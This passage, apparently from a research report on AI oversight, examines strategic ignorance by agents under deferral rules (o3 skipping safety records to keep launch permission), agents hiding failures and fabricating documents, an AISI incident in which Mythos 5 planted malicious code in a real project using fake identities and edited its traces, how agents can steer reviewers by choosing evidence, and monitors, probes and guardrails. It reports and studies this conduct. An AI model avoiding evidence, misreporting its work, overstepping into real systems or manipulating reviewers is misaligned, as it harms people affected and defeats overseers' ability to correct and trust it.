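The first row is expected of any model that maximizes its expected score, because information that comes without penalty or conditions can't lower that score. In the second row, o3 usually skipped records it could read without penalty. When Tafveez deleted the warning but kept the duty, inspection recovered to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. When the same scenarios were compared with and without the warning, the warning made o3 inspect less in half of them and never made GPT-5.5 or Opus inspect less.

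When inspecting the records meant losing 60 points, the duty had the opposite effect on two of the models, which inspected more often. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% to 47% with the duty alone, and to 55% with the warning as well. Opus's rate rose from 72% to 92% with the duty alone, and to 96% with both. The other two models' rates hardly changed. An agent trying to stay ignorant would inspect less often when inspecting could bring a duty.

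The deterrent is even stronger in one of the main benchmark's five conditions, where asking for the report triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project, whatever the report contains. GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet still inspected almost every time in this condition, and o3's rate also went up.

Tafveez suggests that talk of duties and reviews makes inspection seem like part of the procedure rather than optional, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The prompt might also resemble a test of caution, which could lead a model to choose the cautious answer. Neither explanation shows why o3 inspected more under the threat of a review and less under the threat of a duty. Those two results come from different sets of scenarios, and one set offered a named report while the other offered loose records, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

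### Whether o3 was avoiding the truth

The threat to the launch accounted for most of the drop in inspection. The duty to act on the evidence had little effect by itself, and it encouraged two of the models to inspect. Tafveez concludes that this duty was generally not why the models avoided evidence.

This conclusion uses a narrow definition of strategic ignorance, in which the agent avoids knowledge because of the obligation it brings. Under a deferral rule, an agent that finds bad news loses permission to act, and the cancellation warning describes that kind of loss. If avoiding evidence for that reason also counts as strategic ignorance, then o3's fall from 100% to 40% is an example of it.

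Deleting the warning doesn't completely remove the threat. The prompt still states that a delayed launch scores 0 and, in the medium-severity scenarios, that a fix takes two to three weeks. A model that combined those facts would predict that the duty alone would delay the launch and result in a score of 0. The warning made this explicit, which may be why it had such a large effect on o3.

Skipping may also have been a good way for o3 to score points. Suppose a bad finding always ends the launch, for a score of 0. If a system with a problem fails with probability f, launching it anyway scores 100(1 − f) − 150f on average, or 100 − 250f, which is above 0 when f is below 40%. A model would therefore score higher by looking for problems only if it expected them to cause failure more than 40% of the time.

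Many agents under a deferral rule would have less reason to look for safety evidence than the models in SAFE. A model in SAFE loses 150 points for a failed launch whether or not it looked, so the loss is a strict penalty of the kind described in the previous section. If a failure scored 0 instead, and a bad finding still ended the launch, looking could never raise the model's expected score. GPT-5.5 and Opus always looked when they lost no points for looking, but SAFE doesn't show whether they would still look if a failure harmed only the overseer.

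### What the models said about their choices

The models' explanations are weak evidence about their motives. After each choice, the model explained its reasoning in three to five sentences, and a separate classifier model sorted the explanations into categories. It never classified a model as skipping evidence because it preferred not to know. But in most of the main benchmark's scenarios, a bad finding creates no duty, so the models had little reason to prefer ignorance. The classifier also used that category only when an explanation presented ignorance as an advantage, which a model could easily leave out.

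Tafveez tested the models' explanations by changing one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. When the price was removed, the models inspected in 91% to 100% of these cases. Replacing the vague records with a named report changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the report. By contrast, Sonnet mentioned a higher chance of a problem in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

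Removing the duty led o3 to inspect in 64% of 25 cases, Sonnet in 8% of 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. (Opus had no suitable cases.) GPT-5.5 had never skipped records because of a duty when it could inspect them without losing points, so its 23 cases must all have come from scenarios in which inspecting meant losing 60 points. That penalty remained after the duty was removed. Removing the duty could hardly have made GPT-5.5 inspect more, since the duty had encouraged it to inspect. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that o3 responded to the consequences of knowing, but little evidence either way about GPT-5.5.

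### Agents that overlook what they find

An agent may also miss evidence because it doesn't think to look, or doesn't register what it has seen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by putting a task's complete solution where the agent would probably come across it. For command-line and software repair tasks, they left a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. For everyday tasks such as managing email, they added a command that returned the solution, and described that command in the help text.

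| | Runs in which the agent saw the solution (%) | Runs in which it opened or used it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| Everyday tasks (AppWorld) | over 90 | under 7 |

These agents had no bad news to avoid, since the solution would have helped them succeed. They could have suspected a trap, so the researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning in runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no suspicion in either of the two models the researchers examined. In more than 96% of those runs in software repair, the agent never mentioned the solution. An agent might have thought that using the file was cheating and not said so, but very few said they preferred to solve the task themselves.

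One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, used the solution more often when it was encouraged to think more. On the command-line tasks, it did so in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. The share rose to 53% when the researchers also interrupted the model just as it found the solution and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant. Deliberate avoidance seems an unlikely explanation for this pattern.

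That study mostly tested open-weight models from 2025, but newer models also act without the evidence they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. The agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate before refunding it, but the instructions don't list the necessary checks. On tasks that called for a single action, the agents acted before completing the checks in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted.

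The agents also cut corners on tasks where the right outcome was to do nothing, stopping before they had finished the necessary investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. An agent that skipped checks to keep its permission to act would have no reason to skip them and then not act.

Three of the combinations were also tested on a version with one decisive record missing. They still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so most had apparently looked for it and gone ahead without it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly finds that agents have more trouble detecting that information is missing than that they lack a suitable tool.

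Written scenarios like those in SAFE may make agents look more careful than they are. When Lin, Cao and colleagues described a proposed action and asked whether to allow it, three of the combinations answered correctly at least 95% of the time. They succeeded at most 52% of the time when they worked through the same cases with tools. A model that always inspects free evidence offered in a prompt could still fail to look for it during a long task.

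A correct result does not show that the agent looked for evidence before acting. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated airline customer service. In one example, a customer says she booked a flight that morning and wants to cancel it under a 24-hour rule, and the agent cancels it without checking the booking date. If she is telling the truth, the outcome is correct. The study found skipped checks like this in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a booking and the final result was right. An overseer who scores only results would miss these skipped checks, which leave the agent open to being misled by customers who lie.

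Even an explicit instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent reads the relevant material. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) asked ten models, many of them small or old, to summarise the files in a directory. The models produced some output in 86% of runs, but read the main records in only half.

### Telling avoidance from inattention

An agent that avoids bad news should skip a check more often when a bad result would get it stopped, whereas an inattentive agent should skip it about equally often either way. In SAFE, the prompt openly offers the evidence, so o3 can't have overlooked it. Its inspection rate also changed when only the consequences changed. Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for o3's behaviour. In longer tasks, agents do miss information that would help them, so an overseer who finds a skipped check there should suspect inattention first.

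She could try different remedies to see which problem she has. A reminder should help an inattentive agent, as it did in Engländer and colleagues' experiment, but shouldn't do much for one that weighed the consequences and decided not to look. Removing the consequences should help the agent that decided not to look, but not the inattentive one.

A more convincing experiment would use real tasks. SAFE puts the check, its price and the odds into a single prompt, which a model could easily recognise as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that detects a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because its actions have no real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage by Gemini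 agents to near zero. The 40% figure for o3 and the perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus might change just as much in a realistic setting.

The experiment should also avoid stating the incentives. Telling a model that a bad finding may cancel its project prompts it to consider that loss, whereas a deployed agent would have to work out the consequences itself or have learned them in training.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of training, because SAFE tests models as their developers released them. A developer could train two copies of a coding model under a rule that sends a patch to a reviewer when the model's confidence is below 0.8, and give both copies optional tests to run. One copy would earn a reward only when its patch went ahead, while the other would earn the same reward whether its patch went ahead or was sent to a reviewer. Neither copy should be penalized for failures,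 since a penalty would give it a reason to run the tests. If the first copy skipped more tests than the second, and did so mainly when its confidence was already above 0.8, the rule would have taught it to avoid evidence that could lower its confidence. If both skipped tests equally often, inattention would be the likelier cause.

Around 400 comparable decisions from each copy would be enough to detect a ten-percentage-point difference fairly reliably. The developer should count skipped tests from the command log, because training can teach a model to skip a test without giving ignorance as its reason.

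## How an agent can influence a reviewer through what the reviewer sees

An agent may run its tests, report a confidence below the threshold and hand the case to a reviewer. The reviewer then makes the decision, but usually from a summary the agent wrote and files it attached. Economists have worked out how far a person who chooses the evidence can sway a decision-maker who knows exactly how that person chooses it.

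### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. He must by law report everything it finds.

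An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to convictions in 60%, because it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she works out that the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts even though the prosecutor has told her nothing false and she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

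The investigation doesn't help the judge. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The prosecutor can get convictions in at most 60% of cases. Evidence that makes the judge more confident of guilt in some cases must make her less confident in others, so her average belief after the investigation must still be 30%. If she convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. The prosecutor reaches this limit by designing the investigation so that incriminating results only just convince her and every other result proves innocence.

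### The same limit applied to review

The same reasoning applies to the patch for the payment system. Suppose the agent and the reviewer both think the patch has a 0.7 chance of working, and she approves only patches that she thinks have at least a 0.8 chance. If she could learn the truth, she would approve 70% of such patches. By choosing the evidence she sees, the agent can win approval for up to 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, of them, the same limit as for an agent at 0.70 that picks its own test. To reach that limit, the agent needs a test that all good patches and about 58% of bad ones pass. A test that covered only the most common kinds of payment might work.

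Suppose that the overseer loses 1 when a good patch is blocked and 4 when a bad one is approved, which keeps the break-even point at 0.8. If she refused every patch at 0.7, she would lose 0.7 on average, because 70% of them would be good. She would lose the same amount by relying on the agent's test, because 17.5% of all the patches would be bad ones that the reviewer approved, and 0.175 × 4 = 0.7.

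The table shows how the limit depends on the confidence both sides start with.

| Starting confidence | Approved if the reviewer learns the truth (%) | Most the agent can get approved (%) | Share of bad patches approved at that limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 37.5 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 87.5 | 58 |
| 0.78 | 78 | 97.5 | 89 |

Evidence chosen by the agent therefore does the most damage just below the threshold, because the reviewer needs little persuading there. If she is already willing to approve, the agent does best to show her nothing new, for the same reason that an agent above the threshold gains by skipping a check.

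As with tests that an agent picks for itself, a higher standard would make the evidence more useful. If the reviewer required a 0.95 chance that a patch is good, the average loss would fall to 0.15. But this standard would be hard to stick to, because when a patch with a 0.85 chance reaches her, refusing it loses 0.85 on average and approving it loses only 0.6. A written rule that she can't waive would help, though it would make her refuse some patches that she ought to approve.

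Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when he designs the investigation. An agent has often seen the results before it decides what to attach, and it might leave some out or make some up. Even so, it couldn't get more than 87.5% of its patches approved by a reviewer who correctly allowed for this, because her beliefs would have to average 0.7. That limit doesn't apply if the reviewer takes the evidence at face value.

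### Letting the reviewer pick the evidence

Suppose a patch changes ten files, and a bad patch has a visible flaw in three of them. The reviewer has time to read two. If the agent chooses which two she reads, it can always choose clean ones, so finding no flaws gives her no evidence that the patch is good. If she picks two at random, she has a 53% chance of finding a flaw in a bad patch, and finding none raises her confidence that the patch is good from 0.70 to 0.83.

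| Who picks the files | Patches approved (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks two, and the reviewer treats them as a random sample | 100 | 1.20 |
| Agent picks two, and the reviewer knows they tell her nothing | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reviewer picks two at random | 84 | 0.56 |
| Reviewer picks four at random | 75 | 0.20 |

The reviewer does worst when the agent picks the files and she doesn't take that into account. She reads the same number of files as in the third row, finds nothing wrong and approves every bad patch. She couldn't tell from the files she reads that she had made a mistake.

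Picking files at random ignores what an honest agent knows. After hours in the codebase, the agent may know that only two of the ten files are risky, and a reviewer choosing at random would probably miss at least one of them. She could let the agent nominate some files and choose a few more herself, as long as she treats finding no problems in the agent's files as only weak evidence that the rest are safe.

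### Why a loyal assistant might hide something

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that an agent whose goals are closer to the reviewer's can show her less than one whose goals are further from hers. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants sometimes does best by reducing what she sees. Similarly, an assistant with private information sometimes does best by not asking her.

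They define observation interference as taking an action when another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who knew nothing else about the situation could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting parts, but could not produce the first from the second.

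In one of their examples, a programmer lists the available versions of a software package and installs one. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list, so it removes the incompatible ones. If three of the six available versions are compatible, she would pick a working one half the time from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

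Each deletion is interference, because the full list contains everything in the short one. But if the programmer knows how the assistant chooses what to delete, the short list gives her new information about which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant and a human who coordinate perfectly sometimes need interference in single actions, but never when it is judged over the assistant's whole policy in this way. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, so they call it interference rather than deception.

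An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees to find out what the human wants. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two machines, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her and doesn't know whether she would prefer one with graphics processors, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The false description might lead her to pick a slightly worse machine now, but the assistant can then choose the kind she wants later.

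The remaining motive is to protect the human from her own mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page states which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the manual, the human chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86. With the summary, she knows only that the difference is 4 on average. She then chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93, so an assistant that shared her goals would show her the summary.

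Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never has to delete anything to inform the human if it can send her unlimited messages, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't. It also doesn't have to disguise her options to learn her preferences if she can tell it what they are, or if she makes choices that help it learn them. Free communication doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to interfere with what she sees to protect her from mistakes. That incentive can arise even when neither side has private information. They also point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

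An overseer who finds that an agent left something out should ask whether the agent had another way to show what was important. If a review form has room only for a list of files, the agent may have shortened the list to steer the reviewer towards the important ones. That explanation is much weaker if the agent could have attached every file and used a comment box to point out the ones that mattered most.

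Sharing the human's goals can also lead an assistant to reveal more. In another example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 to the human if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gets her 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and colleagues, which showed that training a model on people's ratings can reward it for hiding error messages. An agent trained to win approval would have the same incentive when it wrote for a reviewer.

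### Agents that concealed failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents tell users when they can't do what the users asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle. For example, an agent might have to answer a question from an attached file when the tool for reading the file failed or the file lacked the answer. The user could see only the agent's final report. The researchers counted a run as deceptive if the report made the task look successful when it wasn't.

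In 97.5% of cases where it couldn't open the file, Kimi-k2 answered without mentioning the problem. GPT-4.1 did so least often, in 27.5% of cases. When the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name, GLM-4.5 answered from that file in 90% of cases without mentioning the switch. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it and presented it as the original. Prompts designed to prevent this helped only a little.

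Concealment was more common when the task demanded a strict output format, such as a multiple-choice answer. Such a format has no obvious place to report that a file wouldn't open, so some of these agents may have just been following the format. This explanation works less well for the invented documents. The definition of deception also doesn't require intent to mislead, so it would include an agent that failed to notice the error. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

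### The fake accounts

A more serious case began in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents attempting a simulated hacking challenge with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It needed the project maintainer's approval, so it created several false identities and used them to press for it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

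False identities work differently from the prosecutor's choice of investigation. The prosecutor has to report honestly, and the judge knows that he is choosing the evidence. The invented people's opinions were meant to look independent, and they would persuade only someone who didn't know that they all came from the same agent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation for AISI, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked separately, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it went on attacking just as often. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm. How much the models differ is less clear. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real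 GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%.

The model's written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer, because it may justify the actions the reviewer is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI, though human programmers use such tools too. They found no clearly bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

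The agents in the study by Guo and colleagues and in the AISI test were trying to finish a task, and no rule stopped them for reporting low confidence. Both cases show that agents can mislead people who judge their work, but not that a deferral rule would cause them to. AISI also cautions that it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### How much a reviewer can take in

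Even with full access, a reviewer can't read everything. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished a task, but a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that a reviewer needs to understand what the agent can do, see what it did, be able to control it and have time to step in. Companies often supply only an approval prompt or a pause button, which is of little use if the reviewer can't tell when to intervene.

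They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its reviewer gets used to finding nothing wrong. A deferral rule should reduce this problem. If the agent's confidence is calibrated and the threshold is 0.8, more than a fifth of the cases it refers will be bad, so the reviewer will see failures regularly.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find the decisions a user ought to check. For example, an agent analysing data might drop incomplete records, which changes the population that the results describe. The evidence for such a choice may be scattered across messages, tool results and files. The researchers asked eight language models, acting as monitors, to find these decisions.

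For one set of tasks, the researchers made five software changes that contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests. One change made the program accept answers with a similar meaning, although it was supposed to count only exact matches as correct. A reviewer who relied on a summary that truthfully reported all tests had passed would approve changes like these.

Another set came from real coding sessions in which users had later objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only what happened before the objection. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores for identifying the decision the user objected to ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The researchers then used a program to sort the record into related activities and link each piece of evidence to its source. Seven of the eight monitors improved, but most gains were small, and the new scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. The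 largest gain was Claude Sonnet 5's, from 0.38 to 0.48.

Human reviewers might do better or worse than these monitors. The sorting program has a clear advantage over a summary by the agent because the agent doesn't decide what gets included. The agent can still slant the messages it writes as it works, so a reviewer should give more weight to tool results than to the agent's account of them.

### What review still catches

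A reviewer who sees only the evidence that suits the agent best may still be better than none. In the patch example, the average loss would be 1.2 if every patch at 0.7 confidence went ahead. If the reviewer knows how the agent chose the evidence, she stops 42% of the bad patches and none of the good ones, which cuts the average loss to 0.7. The overseer could also get 0.7 by refusing every patch at that confidence, but then none of the good ones would go live. The reviewer's figure doesn't include her time, which could use up the whole benefit.

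The AISI incident is practical evidence for keeping human reviewers. The maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from the fake accounts, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI also reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A more capable agent might write more convincing messages, or a busier maintainer might look less closely.

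Some precautions work even if nobody realizes the agent is being deceptive. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for handling malicious software, where it could do no damage however persuasive the agent's messages had been.

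## Measuring uncertainty from outside the agent

Instead of relying on the confidence an agent reports, an overseer can compare several answers to the same question, read the model's internal activity, or have a separate model estimate the chance of harm. She can also keep the agent's report and audit it. With any of these methods, an agent would have to do more than report a higher number to defeat the rule.

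### Asking the same question again

Language models generate text partly at random, so their answers vary between attempts. If an agent gives the same answer in eight of ten separate attempts, the overseer can use 80% as a measure of its confidence. Lin and colleagues, who surveyed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, explain that the overseer should compare the answers' meanings, not their wording. Two software patches can do the same job with different code, so the overseer would have to run both on the same inputs and compare the results.

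The agent could raise this figure dishonestly only by giving the same answer every time, however unsure it was. Adding a confident sentence to its report wouldn't change the figure.

Honest error is the bigger problem. Agreement between repeated answers measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and an agent that has misread the documentation may write the same bug ten times. The overseer therefore needs to test the agent on tasks with known results to find out how often answers with 80% agreement are right.

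Researchers developed these methods almost entirely for single questions, where Lin and colleagues consider them mature. The methods are harder to apply to agents. An overseer can't have an agent refund the same charge ten times to test its consistency, so the overseer would need a copy of the system in which to repeat the step. Two runs may also diverge after a few steps, which leaves little to compare. Lin and colleagues add that a score at the end of a run comes too late, because the overseer needs to know during the run whether stepping in would change the outcome. In their data, averaging over all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, so an overseer should check any measure separately for early and late steps.

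### Asking different models

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each judge whether a patch is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with one where half of each model's errors come from patches that fool all three.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| How often all three agree (%) | 52 | 73 |
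| How often they are right when they agree (%) | 98.5 | 86 |

Shared errors make the models agree more often and make their agreement less reliable. An overseer who assumed the models' errors were independent would be reassured by the frequent agreement, but unanimous verdicts would be wrong nine times as often as she expected. She can test the assumption on patches with known results. All three models would be wrong together on 0.8% of patches if their errors were independent, and on 10% in the shared case.

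An agent could defeat this check by influencing what the other models read. It can mislead all of them at once if they work from its summary, but if they work from the original files and run their own tests, the agent would have to find a bad patch that all of them accept.

### Reading internal activity

While a model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model that uses those numbers to predict something, such as whether the answer will be right. The overseer fits the probe on tasks with known results and applies it to new ones. A probe of this kind did much better than stated confidence in the question-answering test described at the start.

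Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in games. Three open-weight models played repeated two-choice games, a form of poker, and a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. Each game had hidden facts for the model to infer, such as the opponent's strategy or card. The researchers fitted probes to the model's internal activity just before it chose its move, and separately asked the model what it believed. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activity.

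A probe might do the inference itself instead of reading the model's conclusion. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of simple predictor to the raw record of the game. It did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which can mostly be worked out by counting past moves. But it did little better than chance on facts that required more complicated reasoning, so the model must have done much of that reasoning.

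The internal beliefs were brittle, though. When the model had to identify which of two described strategies an opponent was using, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type of opponent had separate strategies for two kinds of round. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the model first had to work out the strategies from the opponents' payoffs.

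The beliefs also got worse during play. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in belief and the changes that probability theory requires. It fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of the two-choice games and by the third turn of the other two games, and many agents work for far longer than that.

If a probe indicates a 60% chance of success and the agent reports 85%, the agent may be lying, or it may have failed to use what it knew. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best move given their own internal beliefs, so they were failing to use helpful information they had.

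Other tools turn a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together at Anthropic. One writes a description of the activity, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to contain information about the original activity. Because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

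Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool put the rate of this belief above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though the model hardly ever mentioned it in most of them. The tool's descriptions help show what a model has left unsaid, but they don't supply the probability that a deferral rule needs.

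An agent would have to change its internal activity to defeat a reading of it, which is harder than changing a number in a report. The more immediate limit is the accuracy of the readings, as the games showed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that improving, testing and using such readings has become more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

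An overseer could use the probe's reading as a second trigger, sending a case to the reviewer if either the agent's reported confidence or the probe's reading falls below its threshold. A faulty probe could then cause unnecessary reviews, but it could never by itself let a case skip review. The danger is that the overseer might trust the probe enough to lower the threshold for the agent's report.

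### A separate model that can veto an action

An estimator that gains nothing from approval has no reason to inflate its figures. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed building one, called Scientist AI. It would predict what happens in the world, including what agents do, without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the latest version, which is a theoretical design with a mathematical safety argument, not a finished system.

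In this design, software would label most of the training text as claims somebody made, and label as fact only things such as direct measurements, proofs and computed results. "The tests passed" in an agent's summary would become "the agent wrote that the tests passed", and the predictor would then estimate the probability that the tests did pass. This would help against an agent that tries to sway a reviewer, because the predictor would treat the agent's statements only as evidence to explain. But Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must achieve without giving a method for it.

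Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. If it did, it could favour predictions that steer events over true ones. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as further facts for the predictor to explain.

The predictor can then serve as a guardrail. Before an action, the predictor estimates the probability, p, of a specified harm with and without the action. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds by at least a set limit. The table shows how a limit of 0.5 would work.

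| Chance of harm if blocked | Chance of harm if allowed | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Blocked |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Blocked |
| 20% | 28% | 0.44 | Allowed |

For small risks, the limit responds to how many times larger the risk becomes. That works for a catastrophe that should almost never happen, but less well for the payment system, because an overseer who loses 5 for every failed patch would worry more about an extra eight percentage points of failure risk than about an extra 0.1 percentage points.

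Small increases can also accumulate. Twenty actions that each raised the log-odds by 0.1 would all pass, but if the increases added up, they would take a 1% risk to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They also assume that doing nothing is the safe choice, which isn't true when a security repair is urgent.

Their safety argument concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of harm beyond the limit for the whole deployment. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training and prove that

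chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest dangerous share in any group before training × how much training can multiply that share.

As an illustration, if the largest share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training shouldn't multiply it much because nothing in training rewards that coordination.

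This argument doesn't cover the most ordinary failure under a deferral rule, an honest mistake by the estimator that lets a bad patch through. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as questions designed to mislead the predictor. An agent seeking approval it shouldn't get would most likely try to mislead the predictor with such questions, since it can't reward the predictor but may control much of what the predictor reads. If the agent instead makes its action safer to get past the guardrail, that is the result the overseer wanted.

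*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another objection, to an earlier version of the proposal. Bengio and his co-authors had acknowledged that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But if a trustworthy model that capable existed, there would seem to be no reason to keep using the untrusted one. One possible answer is that a predictor only estimates probabilities, so someone or something else still has to do tasks such as writing a patch. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect, but that would make the system an alternative to today's agents rather than a way to supervise them.

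Existing guardrail models are designed to do much less, and they make many mistakes. *OSGuard* (2026) tested models that judge whether each step of an agent operating a computer is allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with suitable instructions, was right 60.2% of the time. DeAction, a guardrail designed for an earlier benchmark and run on the same model, was right 58% of the time and was slow to label steps unsafe. DeAction did better than the instructions alone on a set of standard computer tasks, so a guardrail's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

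### Evidence that nobody gathered

An outside estimate doesn't stop an agent from avoiding evidence that would lower its confidence. The agent in the first section has 0.82 confidence in its patch but hasn't run the full tests. An unbiased estimator with the same files would also give 0.82. Ten repeated answers would rest on the same incomplete evidence, and a probe can't reveal the result of a test that hasn't been run. Lin and colleagues make the related point that faulty tools and changing environments cause uncertainty that inspecting the model can't measure.

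The estimator therefore needs its own access to evidence. If it can run the tests, it will detect that the patch fails, even if the agent avoided running them. If it can't, it could at least report that the results would probably change its estimate a great deal. In the example, the tests would move the estimate to either 0.95 or 0.30, which is a good reason to run them first.

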